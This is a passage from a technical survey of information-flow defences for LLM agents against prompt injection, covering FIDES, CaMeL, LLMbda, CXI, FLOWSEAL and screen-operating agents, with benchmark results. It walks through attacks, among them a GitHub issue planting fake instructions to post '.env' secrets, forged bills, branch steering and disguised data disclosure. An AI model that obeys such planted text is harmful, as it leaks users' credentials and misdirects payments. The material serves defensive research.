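Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Let *ℓ*₀ be the label on a tool call and *ℓ*₁ to *ℓ*ₙ the labels on its arguments.

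- For a consequential action, such as a payment, the software allows the call only if *ℓ*₀ ⊔ *ℓ*₁ ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓ*ₙ is trusted. One untrusted part is enough to block it.
- For confidentiality, let *S* be the set of people who may read an argument, and *R* the set of people who would receive it. The software allows the call only if *R* ⊆ *S*, so that every recipient is an authorised reader. (In lattice notation this is *S* ⊑ *R*.)

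The confidentiality policy limits what a prompt injection attack can reveal and to whom, but it doesn't prevent the attack. A hostile message could still get the assistant to send Dana something rude, as long as Dana was allowed to read everything in it.

The policy on consequential actions, used alone, lets the agent share a secret with someone new if everything that led to the call was trusted. The reasoning is that only the user could then have caused the disclosure, so it was probably intentional. Security researchers call this robust declassification, where declassification means deliberately lowering a secrecy label. A tool that enforces both policies is safer, but it would also refuse when the user wanted to show a document to a new person.

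In tests on AgentDojo, the researchers assigned a policy to each tool. The agent could send email if the recipients were authorised readers or the call came from a trusted context. Adding people to a calendar event required both conditions. Payments and password changes required a trusted context. The software also treated untrusted links in outgoing messages as possible leaks.

These working policies were looser than the formula for consequential actions, because they checked the label on the call but not those on its arguments. An agent could therefore decide in a trusted context to pay a bill, then take the amount from the bill, which is untrusted. This makes the agent far more useful, since few users type out every detail of a payment, but someone who can alter the bill might also be able to alter the payment.

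### Hiding results in variables

The basic loop fails when the email assistant has to find the date of the office move and tell Dana. The inbox search returns messages that outsiders could have written, so the context is labeled untrusted, and the call that sends the note to Dana inherits that label. If the policy requires a trusted context, the software blocks the note even though there was no attack.

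Before FIDES adds a tool result to the context, it compares the label on each part of the result with the context's label. If adding a part would raise the context's label, FIDES stores that part in memory as a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can read everything else as usual.

The comparison works field by field, so the planner (the part of the agent that chooses the next tool call) might receive an email's timestamp as plain text but only references for the subject and body. It can put a reference into a later tool call, and the software substitutes the real value just before the tool runs. Docker's proxy, described earlier, uses placeholders for keys in a similar way.

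A hidden value keeps its own label, so a trusted call can have an untrusted argument. A policy for the messaging tool could require the recipient to come from trusted text but let the message body come from a web search. This distinction is impossible with the basic loop, because the model writes the whole call after reading everything, so every part gets the same label.

One recorded run shows how much a planner can do without reading the data. The user asked the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The software hid the channel names because outsiders could have chosen them. The planner asked for each channel's messages in turn and got lists of references. The fourth list was empty, so it added Alice to the channel stored under the fourth reference without learning the channel's name. Anyone who could post in these channels could still have influenced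 the choice by changing the number of messages, and this kind of label doesn't cover such indirect effects.

The design can hide both untrusted and secret text from the planner, but in the experiments the software created variables only to hide untrusted text. Secret text from trusted sources still entered the context, and the policies had to stop it from leaving. The experiments therefore show how least-privilege context can withhold hostile text, but they show less about withholding private data.

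### A second model without tools

An agent may still need information from text that is hidden from its planning model. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, a design now called the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans and calls tools without ever reading untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. If a message tells the quarantined model to forward the whole inbox, the model can only write text in response.

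In FIDES the planner consults the quarantined model through a tool. It writes a question, names the variables that the quarantined model should read, and specifies the type of answer it wants. The answer goes into a new variable, which inherits the labels of everything the quarantined model read. With this tool, the task about the office move could go as follows:

1. The planner searches the inbox for "office move" and receives references to the messages.
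2. It asks the quarantined model what date the messages give, and requires the answer to be a date.
3. It receives a reference to the answer.
4. It calls the sending tool with Dana as the recipient and the reference in the body.
5. The software finds that the planner chose the tool and the recipient in a trusted context. It inserts the date and sends the note.

A hostile message could make the assistant give Dana the wrong date. It couldn't change the recipient or add other actions, because the planner never received the message. Dana may not have been entitled to read the original messages, but the email policy allows the disclosure because the user's request led to it.

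Costa and colleagues classify tasks by whether the right sequence of tool calls depends on hidden data, and they call a task data independent if the sequence does not. Their examples all start with the user's three most recent emails.

| Request | Who needs to read the emails | What the planner needs to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Send them to someone on Slack | Nobody | Nothing |
| Send a summary of them on Slack | The quarantined model | Nothing |
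| Create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting | The quarantined model | Whether there is a meeting request |

In the last task, the planner needs the answer before it can choose its next step. FIDES gives it a tool called "inspect", which puts a variable's contents into the context. Inspecting an email exposes the planner to everything in it, and the context's label rises accordingly. Inspecting the quarantined model's answer is safer if the software has strictly limited what that answer can be.

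### Why a yes-or-no answer carries less risk

A prompt injection needs enough text to specify an action and usually a target, and "yes" or "no" is too short to do that. If the quarantined model can return only one of those two words, an attacker who completely controls it can still only choose which one it returns.

One can measure this limit in bits. A choice between *n* possible answers carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit, a choice from eight actions carries 3, and a date within the next ten years carries about 12. A 200-character sentence, with each character drawn from the 95 on an ordinary keyboard, could carry up to about 1,300 bits, enough for an email address and an instruction to use it.

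FIDES can include the type of an answer in its labels. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer as safe enough for a consequential action while still refusing an untrusted sentence. Raising a trust label in this way is called endorsement.

The software enforces the limit with constrained decoding, which prevents the model from choosing any token that would break the required format. An instruction to "answer only yes or no" would not be enough, because the hostile text could cause the quarantined model to ignore it.

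In an example run, a user asked the agent to check the reviews of the Le Marais Boutique hotel in Paris and book it for four nights in January if its rating was above 4. The software hid the reviews from the planner. The planner had the quarantined model read them, inspected an answer that contained only the word "true", and made the reservation. The final message to the user included a summary of the reviews, which was also passed by reference so that the planner never read it. A dishonest reviewer might have tricked the agent into booking a bad hotel, but could not have made it send anyone the user's passport number. Under the strictest policy, this booking would fail because the word "true" came from untrusted text.

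Several small answers can together reveal a secret. A four-digit PIN contains just over 13 bits, so an attacker who can choose the questions and observe the answers can learn one from 14 yes-or-no answers. A careful policy would limit the number of such answers as well as their size. Garby and colleagues object that when a small answer passes a policy, a reviewer of that run can't tell whether it was a harmless exception or a leak. They prefer requiring an explicit command in the program wherever someone raises a trust label, so that auditors have a list of places to check.

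The evidence for constrained decoding is also thin. Costa and colleagues left it out of their AgentDojo experiments because most of the tasks did not need it. The argument that a one-bit answer can hardly contain an instruction is convincing without an experiment, but it is harder to guess how often such small answers are enough for real tasks.

### CaMeL writes the whole plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, plans the sequence of steps before the agent reads any untrusted data, whereas FIDES plans one step at a time. CaMeL's privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter then runs the program, calling tools and the quarantined model where the program requires them.

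Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a sample program for telling a colleague about a meeting. It has three steps:

1. Read the messages in the "general" channel.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them.
3. Send a message to that address with the text "Meeting at 3pm".

The privileged model writes all three lines before the interpreter fetches any messages, and it never receives the messages. A program can also contain branches, for instance to create a calendar event if an email contains a meeting request and to stop otherwise. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can affect which branch the program takes but can't add a new one. The paper calls this control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted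 information.

An attacker can still tamper with the data that a fixed plan uses. For example, someone could post their own address in the channel and claim it is Bob's new one. The program would run exactly as written and send the message to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short Python function checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows the call or denies it with a reason. A policy that denies messages to addresses taken from untrusted text would block this attack.

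Because the whole program exists before anything runs, software can also check it in advance. CaMeLoT, an addition to CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, does this. It translates the program into a diagram of every path the program could take, marks values from untrusted sources, and uses a standard verification tool to look for a path that breaks a rule. One rule is that neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment may come from untrusted data. If the tool finds a violation, CaMeLoT sends the privileged model a description of the path and prompts it to correct the program.

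CaMeLoT's advance check catches some problems that CaMeL would find only late or not at all. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect the missing approval when the program tried to do so, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. CaMeLoT can reject the program before the first tool call. It can also enforce a rule that the agent must eventually close or escalate every incident ticket it opens, which CaMeL can't naturally express because its policies examine one call at a time. The advance check treats loops approximately, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

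CaMeL suits requests that contain enough information to plan the whole task. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever Dana's last email says, the privileged model would have to write the program without access to Dana's instructions. FIDES could reveal the email to its planner and continue, but the context would then be untrusted and the policies would block most consequential actions. Neither design can safely let the contents of an untrusted email freely determine which powerful tools the agent uses, which seems to be a limit of information-flow control in general.

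*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) proposes TACIT, a more flexible way to get the same separation. The paper points out that CaMeL's programs can't define their own functions, and that CaMeL's tags disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. FIDES handles this second problem by labelling the conversation. In TACIT, agents write code in Scala, a full programming language, and the compiler checks it before it runs. Classified data stays in a wrapper, so the agent never holds it as readable text.

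Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language in which developers can create the isolation themselves. Its "fork" command copies the current conversation, uses the copy for one job and then discards it. A program can read an untrusted email in the copy and return only the answer, with a label attached. Because the email never enters the main conversation, the main conversation's label doesn't rise. Another command, "clear", empties the conversation. Developers can use these commands to isolate one step and not the next, whereas FIDES and CaMeL build two separate models into their designs.

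### A malicious GitHub issue

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. The agent can read issues, read and write files in the repository, and post public comments. An attacker opens an issue about a build that fails on macOS and adds a paragraph below the error message that imitates a system instruction. In it, the attacker falsely claims that a maintainer has authorised access to the repository's secrets, and tells the agent to read ".env", a file where developers often keep passwords and keys, and post its contents as a reply.

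In the first version of the example, the developer lets the main model read the issue.

| What the agent does | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|
| Receives the request to sort the issue | Trusted, public |
| Reads the issue, including the planted paragraph | Untrusted, public |
| Obeys the paragraph and opens the ".env" file | Untrusted, private |
| Tries to post the contents as a comment | The software blocks the call |

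The developer has set the comment tool to accept only public data, and the context now contains private data, so the software can either block the call or ask the user to approve it, naming the tool and the label responsible. If the planted paragraph had told the agent to overwrite a file instead, the software would have refused because the developer has set the file-writing tool to reject calls from an untrusted context.

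In this version, the model follows the attacker's instructions, opens the file and has the passwords in its context before anything stops it. The last check is the only protection, and a user who approves requests without reading them could defeat it. A credential broker would add a second layer by keeping the real passwords out of the file.

The post is also inconsistent about why the software blocks the comment. Its introduction suggests that the agent can't comment at all while untrusted text is in the context, but the detailed steps and the code restrict only private data. If the detailed steps are right, an attacker could still get the agent to post a comment without private data, such as false advice to other users about fixing the bug. To prevent that, a developer would have to make the comment tool reject untrusted contexts too, and the agent would then need approval to reply to an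 issue it had read.

In the second version, the developer leaves the automatic hiding switched on, which is the default. The attack then goes differently:

1. The agent calls the tool that reads the issue. The software stores the text and gives the main model a reference with the label "untrusted, public".
2. The main model asks the quarantined model to summarise the bug report in two sentences.
3. The quarantined model reads the planted paragraph. It may even write out a command to open the ".env" file, but it has no tools, so the command is only text.
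4. The software labels the quarantined model's output as untrusted and stores it as another variable.
5. The main model continues to sort the issue. It has received no instruction to open the ".env" file, so it has no reason to do so. The checks on comments and files still apply.

In this version, the attack fails when the agent reads the issue, two steps earlier than in the first version, and the passwords stay out of the context. This version requires a second model call, and the main model has to work without the original wording of the report.

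The summary is the weak point because, if it is free text, a planted instruction could remain in it. Microsoft's documentation describes the main model as reasoning over the summary, although the software also stores it as a hidden variable. If the main model does read a free-text summary, the software should then mark the context as untrusted. For this task, the agent could avoid the problem by asking the quarantined model to choose between "bug", "feature request" and "question", since these options are enough to sort the issue and none of them can contain an instruction.

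### The release in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The main package includes it from version 1.3.0 onwards, but developers have to switch it on. According to the documentation, it is still experimental and works only in Python so far. Microsoft recommends ordinary tool calling when all the data comes from one trusted source and goes to one trusted destination, or when the worst an agent can do is give a wrong answer.

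One of the four limitations listed in the announcement is that developers have to label each source of data themselves. The announcement says the software treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so forgetting a label removes the protection without warning. The documentation gives a different default, untrusted and public, and describes it as secure. This second default follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults for integrity but not for confidentiality. If a developer forgot to label a tool that reads private files, the software would treat the files as public and let the agent post them.

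Once an untrusted issue has entered the context, the rest of the run is labeled untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the issue's text. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages or become less strict when the software condenses an old conversation.

Approval requests also show the user only which tool the software stopped and which label caused it, not the full history of how the data got that label. A user who can't tell where the untrusted text came from may find it hard to decide whether to approve the call.

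The quarantined model answers one question at a time and can't hold a longer exchange. This matters in cases like a contract dispute spread over thirty emails, where the right second question depends on the first answer.

Microsoft says in a later post that it has extended the idea to other products. It worked with GitHub to add labels to the server that connects agents to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. GitHub's command-line coding assistant, Copilot CLI, has experimental support, but only for selected tools from that server. Microsoft also built a sample policy for its chat program, Teams, that checks who is in a channel before the agent posts there. The policy allows the message if the call came from a trusted context or if every member may already read the content. Otherwise, the user sees a request that identifies the people who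 would gain access, which is more informative than a plain request to approve a tool.

All these systems depend on correct labels, and the available methods for assigning them are rough. Software can infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, though people may have shared it more widely. GitHub's server labels files and issues in public repositories as public and untrusted, and those in private repositories as private and trusted. Labeling everything in a private repository as trusted is convenient but risky, because an employee can paste a customer's message into a private issue, and the customer's text would then be labeled as trusted too.

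Costa and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by labelling a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. With these labels, FIDES stopped every attack that broke its policies. This shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a developer protecting a real mailbox has no list of future attacks to base the labels on.

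## What do the security guarantees leave open?

Information-flow control can guarantee that an agent won't copy labelled data to the wrong place or take certain actions because a stranger told it to, but the agent's choices may still reveal something about a secret, and the text it passes on may be false. The guarantees also depend on correct labels, and they don't settle what an agent should do when its user wants it to follow instructions in a document.

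### A secret that the program never copies

*Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) describes the goal of this kind of protection as preventing an attacker who observes a system's output from inferring its secret input. Access control and encryption don't ensure this, because a program with permission to read a secret can still reveal it.

The strict version of the goal is called noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer proposed it in 1982, according to *Stack-based access control and secure information flow*. Let *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ mean that two sets of data are the same in everything public, though their secrets may differ. A program *P* satisfies noninterference if, for all such pairs,

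*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ implies *P*(*d*₁) ≈ *P*(*d*₂)

In other words, changing only the secrets never changes the public results.

*Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives a short program that fails this test. The program sets a public variable called "leak" to 0 if a secret number is even and to 1 if it is odd. It never copies the secret number, but anyone who reads "leak" learns whether the number is even. This is an indirect flow (also called an implicit flow). Setting "leak" equal to the secret number would be a direct flow.

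An agent's tool calls can work like the two branches of this program. Suppose a user tells the email assistant to accept Dana's meeting invitation if a confidential job offer is above $100,000, and to decline it otherwise. Neither reply mentions the offer, but if Dana knows about the instruction, she can tell from the reply whether the offer is above $100,000.

### Why FIDES accepts a weaker property

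FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows. Let *g* be the function that describes what the steps of one particular run do to the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every such *g*,

*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂)

Noninterference compares what the program would do with each set of data, while explicit secrecy takes the steps from one run and applies them to both sets. When the secret number is even, the textbook program's only step is to set "leak" to 0. That step has the same public effect whatever the secret is, so the program passes the explicit secrecy test, even though the 0 reveals that the number is even. A step that copied the secret into "leak" would fail.

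Costa and colleagues accept this gap because noninterference would be too restrictive. It would effectively bar an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that might read a secret. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for phones, make the same compromise. Their guarantee also does not cover what an observer could learn from timing or the size of network messages.

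The compromise seems sensible for most assistants, because a single choice usually reveals very little. The risk is greater when an outsider can trigger many choices and observe each one.

Indirect flows are also hard to detect afterwards. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that older tracking tools follow values through a computer's memory, so they lose track when a model paraphrases a text or uses it to choose a tool. FIDES avoids the paraphrasing problem by labelling everything a model writes according to everything it read. *Ghost in the Agent* proposes NeuroTaint, which audits agents for rewritten content, influence on later choices, and data that resurfaces from memory. NeuroTaint works offline, so it can help investigators find a leak but can't prevent one.

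### A theorem checked by computer

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for LLMbda, their small programming language for agents. The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. They wrote the proofs in Lean, which checks each step. The interpreter that calls the model is also written in Lean, and they prove that it matches the language's mathematical description, so a bug in a separate implementation can't undermine the proof.

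Language models pick their words partly at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two sets of inputs that differ only in their secrets. Let *μ*(*x*) and *ν*(*x*) be the probabilities that they lead to the public result *x*. Each set of probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the run never finishes. The theorem guarantees that some third set of probabilities *ω*, adding up to no more than 1, satisfies

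*μ*(*x*) ≤ *ω*(*x*) and *ν*(*x*) ≤ *ω*(*x*) for every result *x*

If both runs always finish, *μ* and *ν* must be identical, so an observer learns nothing. Otherwise, the results may differ. Suppose the assistant always completes its task when the job offer is low, and a policy always stops it when the offer is high. This satisfies the theorem, because *ω* can equal *μ*, but anyone who can see whether the assistant finished learns something about the offer.

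In the theorem's full name, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, "termination-insensitive" means that a secret may affect whether a run finishes. Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on the resulting leak, which is small when runs rarely fail to finish. If 2% of runs fail to finish with either secret, the probability of any public result can differ by at most 2 percentage points between the two secrets.

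A second theorem shows that LLMbda's command for raising a trust label never weakens the protection of secrets. By design, the command can weaken the protection against hostile text.

### Gaps in the earlier designs

Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The first is that when a program branches on a secret, CaMeL raises the labels only on data changed in the branch that runs. Data that the other branch would have changed can therefore reveal the secret while still carrying a public label. The second gap is in how CaMeL retries after a failure. Ordinary code outside the label tracking handles the retries, and whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, so enough retries could reveal the whole secret.

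LLMbda closes the first gap by stopping a program before it makes such a change. To deal with retries, the researchers built an agent called Randori, which tests its program on simulated data and runs it on real data only once the program works.

The theorem in FIDES covers only one fixed agent loop and excludes indirect flows. CaMeL has no comparable theorem. These gaps are serious, but they don't show that anyone has stolen data by exploiting them. An attacker would probably find it hard to make CaMeL's planner write a program that leaks data, because the planner writes its program before the agent reads any hostile text.

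### The banking tests

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each paired with nine attacks. Across three models and three repetitions, Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. They also ran CaMeL with two of the same models. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, label checks on | 75.0% | 64.6% |
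| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Turning on the policy checks roughly halved CaMeL's completion rate. Randori's checks were on throughout, and its completion rate was about the same as CaMeL's with the checks off.

The comparison somewhat favors Randori because it enforced only some of CaMeL's policies and let the model write exceptions into its own program by raising trust labels. Without those exceptions, MiMo-v2.5 completed 54.2% of tasks. The margins of error are also around 20 percentage points or more because there were only 16 tasks.

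The security result includes many easy cases. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool call that the user's task would never involve, so almost any design that plans before reading would have resisted the attack. The other 47 pairs are a better test of the labels, and Randori failed in two of the 423 runs on them.

### When the user wants a document obeyed

Both failures came from the same task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's model had already written an exception that let the file determine the payment, and the software then did what the program allowed.

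The software can't use labels to tell a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file, because both have the same source. It can only block both or allow both. FIDES blocks both, and Costa and colleagues report that this is why it failed many of the banking tasks. CaMeL's designers exclude this case from the threats they set out to stop.

A vague request can completely undo the separation between the two models. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When CaMeL ran without policy checks, its planner sometimes wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a matching tool call. Whoever wrote the file could then choose the agent's actions, and this allowed two attacks that planning in advance would normally have stopped.

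Detectors can struggle to tell attacks from the legitimate requests in ordinary email. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested this with 8,400 emails written in pairs. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, so that one asserted authority and the other was neutral. Meta's detector Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 at telling them apart, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The test was hard because neither email contained the phrases these detectors learn to recognise, such as "ignore all instructions", but attackers don't need to use those phrases either.

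According to *AgentDyn* (2026), most instructions that agents find in outside material are helpful, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. Yet only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to adapt its plan to what it finds, so the benchmark hardly tests whether agents can act on such instructions.

### Permission for each part of an action

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) offers a way for an agent to follow a document in some respects and not in others. Suppose a coding agent reads a log of failed tests. The log is a good source for the name of the broken file, but it shouldn't determine which tool the agent uses, whether the repair counts as approved, or whether the agent tries again.

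The system, called CXI, therefore checks three kinds of permission just before a tool runs:

- **Fields:** each important setting, such as a recipient or a file path, needs a value from a trusted source. A value from untrusted text can fill one particular field if program code has validated it for that field.
- **Effects:** for something like a code change, the software works out exactly what the change would do to the project and authorises only that.
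- **The call itself:** the agent needs permission to act at this moment, which it can use only once. This stops a hostile document from triggering repeated actions.

The software ties all three permissions to a digital fingerprint of the proposed action. If anything changes after the check, the fingerprint no longer matches and the tool doesn't run.

In 400 coding tasks, the agent completed 231 safely, and no unauthorised field, effect or call got through. Of the rest, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the proposed change wasn't authorised, and 35 because an authorised change didn't complete the task. The authorisation check was needed, since models proposed an unauthorised value in 196 of 300 cases in one set of adversarial tests.

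The absence of unauthorised actions shows that the software enforced its policies, but not that the policies were right. With the forged bill, CXI could stop the file from triggering a second payment or a password change, but if the policy let the file supply the recipient and the amount, the first payment would still go to the attacker. Santos-Grueiro also notes that a permitted code change can be a bad one.

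### False statements in permitted messages

Controlling where a message goes does not make it accurate. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing instructions for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. If the model complies, the assistant will send the empty summary to the user's colleague. The call passes the check because the main model chose the tool and the recipient without reading the email. A stricter policy could require the message's contents to be trusted too, but that would also block every accurate summary of an outsider's email.

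How researchers count such cases affects the headline results. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its policies on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and revised the count to zero. Across all the designs they tested, some of the cases they removed were attempts that the software had blocked. In others, the policy allowed the action, such as a Slack message without a link, or the attack changed only the text the agent wrote. A user who received false information in that text might well consider the attack successful.

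Sometimes the benchmark was clearly at fault. It counted an attack as successful when an agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, because the quotation contained the text the benchmark was searching for. Wang and colleagues found that four of the five benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly on such mechanical checks. They recommend examining the agent's whole course of action instead.

### Wrong and missing labels

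The theorems assume the labels are correct. In LLMbda, the tool developer still has to label each source correctly and put checks on every tool that needs them.

A FIDES test run shows the risk of labelling data as trusted too readily. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The software hid the transaction descriptions, which outsiders could have written, but showed the amounts, which it labelled as trusted. The agent judged one amount suspiciously high and changed the password without reading any description. This broke no policy, but whoever sends a payment chooses its amount, so a real bank would have reason to doubt that label.

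Developers can also weaken the guarantee by assigning labels automatically. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might mark a document as trusted once a prompt injection detector passes it. That would make the system more useful, but the guarantee would be only as reliable as the detector. The researchers warn against relying too heavily on such tools.

Even specialists make mistakes when they write these rules. Santos-Grueiro audited the policies for 24 endpoints in the CXI tests, covering 149 fields, and found 18 problems, nine of them high-severity. The problems included approvals that relied on ordinary prose, and text that the policy treated as harmless data even though it could change what a tool did. The audit found no remaining obstacles after revisions, but a firm connecting an agent to its own software may not have anyone able to do such an audit.

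### Data given away on request

An outsider can sometimes get private data from an agent by disguising the disclosure as something else. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested agents that held one person's sensitive information while dealing with someone else who wanted it. The strongest earlier defences told the model to check the requester's identity and ask for consent whenever it received a request for information. The new attacks made the disclosure look like another task, such as helping with a shared document. Against one of these defences, they raised the share of sensitive items leaked from at most 3.0% to between 43.8% and 75.6%.

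The most successful attack on that defence used an indirect flow. The outsider asked the agent to clean up a list that mixed true and false entries about someone. The agent wrote nothing sensitive, but it revealed which entries were true by deleting the false ones.

Shim and colleagues' system, FLOWSEAL, puts the check in program code that intercepts every call that writes or shares data and records which protected facts the agent has read. If the agent then tries to send something to a recipient whom the owner hasn't approved, a separate model compares the message with those facts and labels it "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't receive the conversation, so the outsider can't manipulate it directly. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3% across eight kinds of attack.

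FLOWSEAL also has a theorem stating that protected information can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model wrongly answers "safe". That is a large exception, because deciding whether a message reveals a secret is the hard part. When the researchers replaced the model's answers with a constant "safe", leakage in one attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. With a constant "blocked", the agent completed no ordinary tasks. The paper says that paraphrasing is the most common way secrets get past the check.

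FLOWSEAL is much better at withholding data than at releasing it when it should. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, close to the best rival's 75.9%, but none of those tasks required sensitive data. In a separate test where the owner was willing to consent to sharing, FLOWSEAL delivered only 32.7% of the authorised information, while the other defences delivered between 61.0% and 85.6%.

FIDES checks its policies in program code, as does the design by Shim and colleagues. They mistakenly contrast the two by saying that FIDES leaves enforcement to the model. They didn't test FIDES, so it is unclear how well it would resist these attacks.

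### Approval without thought

Many designs ask the user when their rules can't settle a case. Costa and colleagues warn that this can lead to "confirmation fatigue" and to attacks that trick the user into agreeing. FLOWSEAL tries to limit requests by contacting the data's owner only when an agent tries to share protected data. In its main tests, the simulated owner ignored every request, and in the separate test of sharing, it had instructions to consent. The results therefore don't show how carefully a real person would decide.

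If the word "approved" appears in a log or an email, CXI ignores it and looks for a record from a trusted approval system. This stops an attacker from forging an approval, but a person can still approve something carelessly.

Randori's exceptions are also approvals, but the model grants them instead of the user. Because it does this before reading anything hostile, the protection is real. But Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops an overly permissive model from granting exceptions freely.

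### Agents that operate a screen

The designs so far assume tools with clear meanings, such as one that sends an email to a named person. An agent that operates a computer mostly clicks points on a screen, and the same click could log in, delete a file or open a malicious website. Such agents normally look at the screen before every action, so the model that chooses the actions is exposed to whatever is on it.

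In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) show that a planner can often do without seeing the screen. It writes the whole program in advance, with branches for the situations it expects. Each branch has three stages:

1. **Observe:** a quarantined vision model describes the current screen.
2. **Verify:** another quarantined model compares the description with something the planner predicted, such as "the login page is open", and answers yes or no.
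3. **Act:** the software follows the matching branch and clicks or types. The vision model supplies the position of the button.

These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's usual programs on AgentDojo. About half of each program consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

The researchers tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. For each agent, the table shows how many of the tasks it could ordinarily solve remained solvable with the planner isolated.

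| Agent | Tasks solved in the ordinary way | Still solved on the first attempt | Still solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |

According to the paper's summary, the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but that figure allows five attempts and assumes that someone can tell which one worked. On the first attempt, Claude retained 28%.

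The summary also reports a 19% improvement for small models, but this compares three attempts by the isolated UI-TARS agent with one by the ordinary agent. On the 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically, the isolated agent solved 15.0% on its first attempt and the ordinary agent about 18%. That is surprisingly close for an agent whose planner never sees the screen. All these models are now old, and the results depended mainly on the quality of the planner, so newer models may do better.

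The isolated design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. A version based on FIDES solved a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history to the planner at every step.

As with CaMeL, nothing on a web page can add a new action to the finished program. However, misleading content on a page can cause the vision model to output something false. The software then follows a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation, which might take the agent to an attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. As with the forged bill, the screen agent stays within its approved plan but still does what the attacker wants.

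The usual remedy, a policy on each tool, is hard to apply when the agent acts by clicking. The researchers left such policies out and tried two other checks. One compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code, and the other queried a second, independent model. Some attacks got past each check, and broadening the checks made them interfere with too many harmless tasks.

Branch steering becomes harder as the stakes rise. One false report may be enough to misdirect a routine step that appears in almost every plan, but an attacker who wanted to redirect a bank transfer would have to predict a much more specific plan and cause several false reports that fit together.

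## How much task performance do these designs cost?

The loss in task performance depends heavily on the model and on how strictly the policy treats untrusted text. On AgentDojo, hiding text from the planner lowered FIDES's task completion rate by about 6 percentage points with a reasoning model and 24 points with a weaker model. Enforcing policies usually reduced completion more, and reported completion rates for such designs range from about 30% to 63% on that benchmark. Much of this spread comes from differences between the tests.

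### Four kinds of cost

A design that withholds context can make an assistant less useful in four ways:

- Some tasks become impossible, such as doing whatever Dana's last email says.
- The planner fails at tasks the policy allows, because it can't work with text it can't read. In one AgentDojo task, FIDES failed to find the right password reset link because its planner couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones.
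- The agent makes more model calls, which take time and money.
- The software interrupts the user more often to ask for approval.

Task utility combines the first two costs and excludes the others, so an agent that asked its user forty questions but finished every task would still get a perfect score.

### What FIDES lost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks with a basic planner, which reads everything, and with FIDES, which hides untrusted text in variables. They tested each with the policy checks on and off. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four kinds of task.

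| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, checks off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic, checks on | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |

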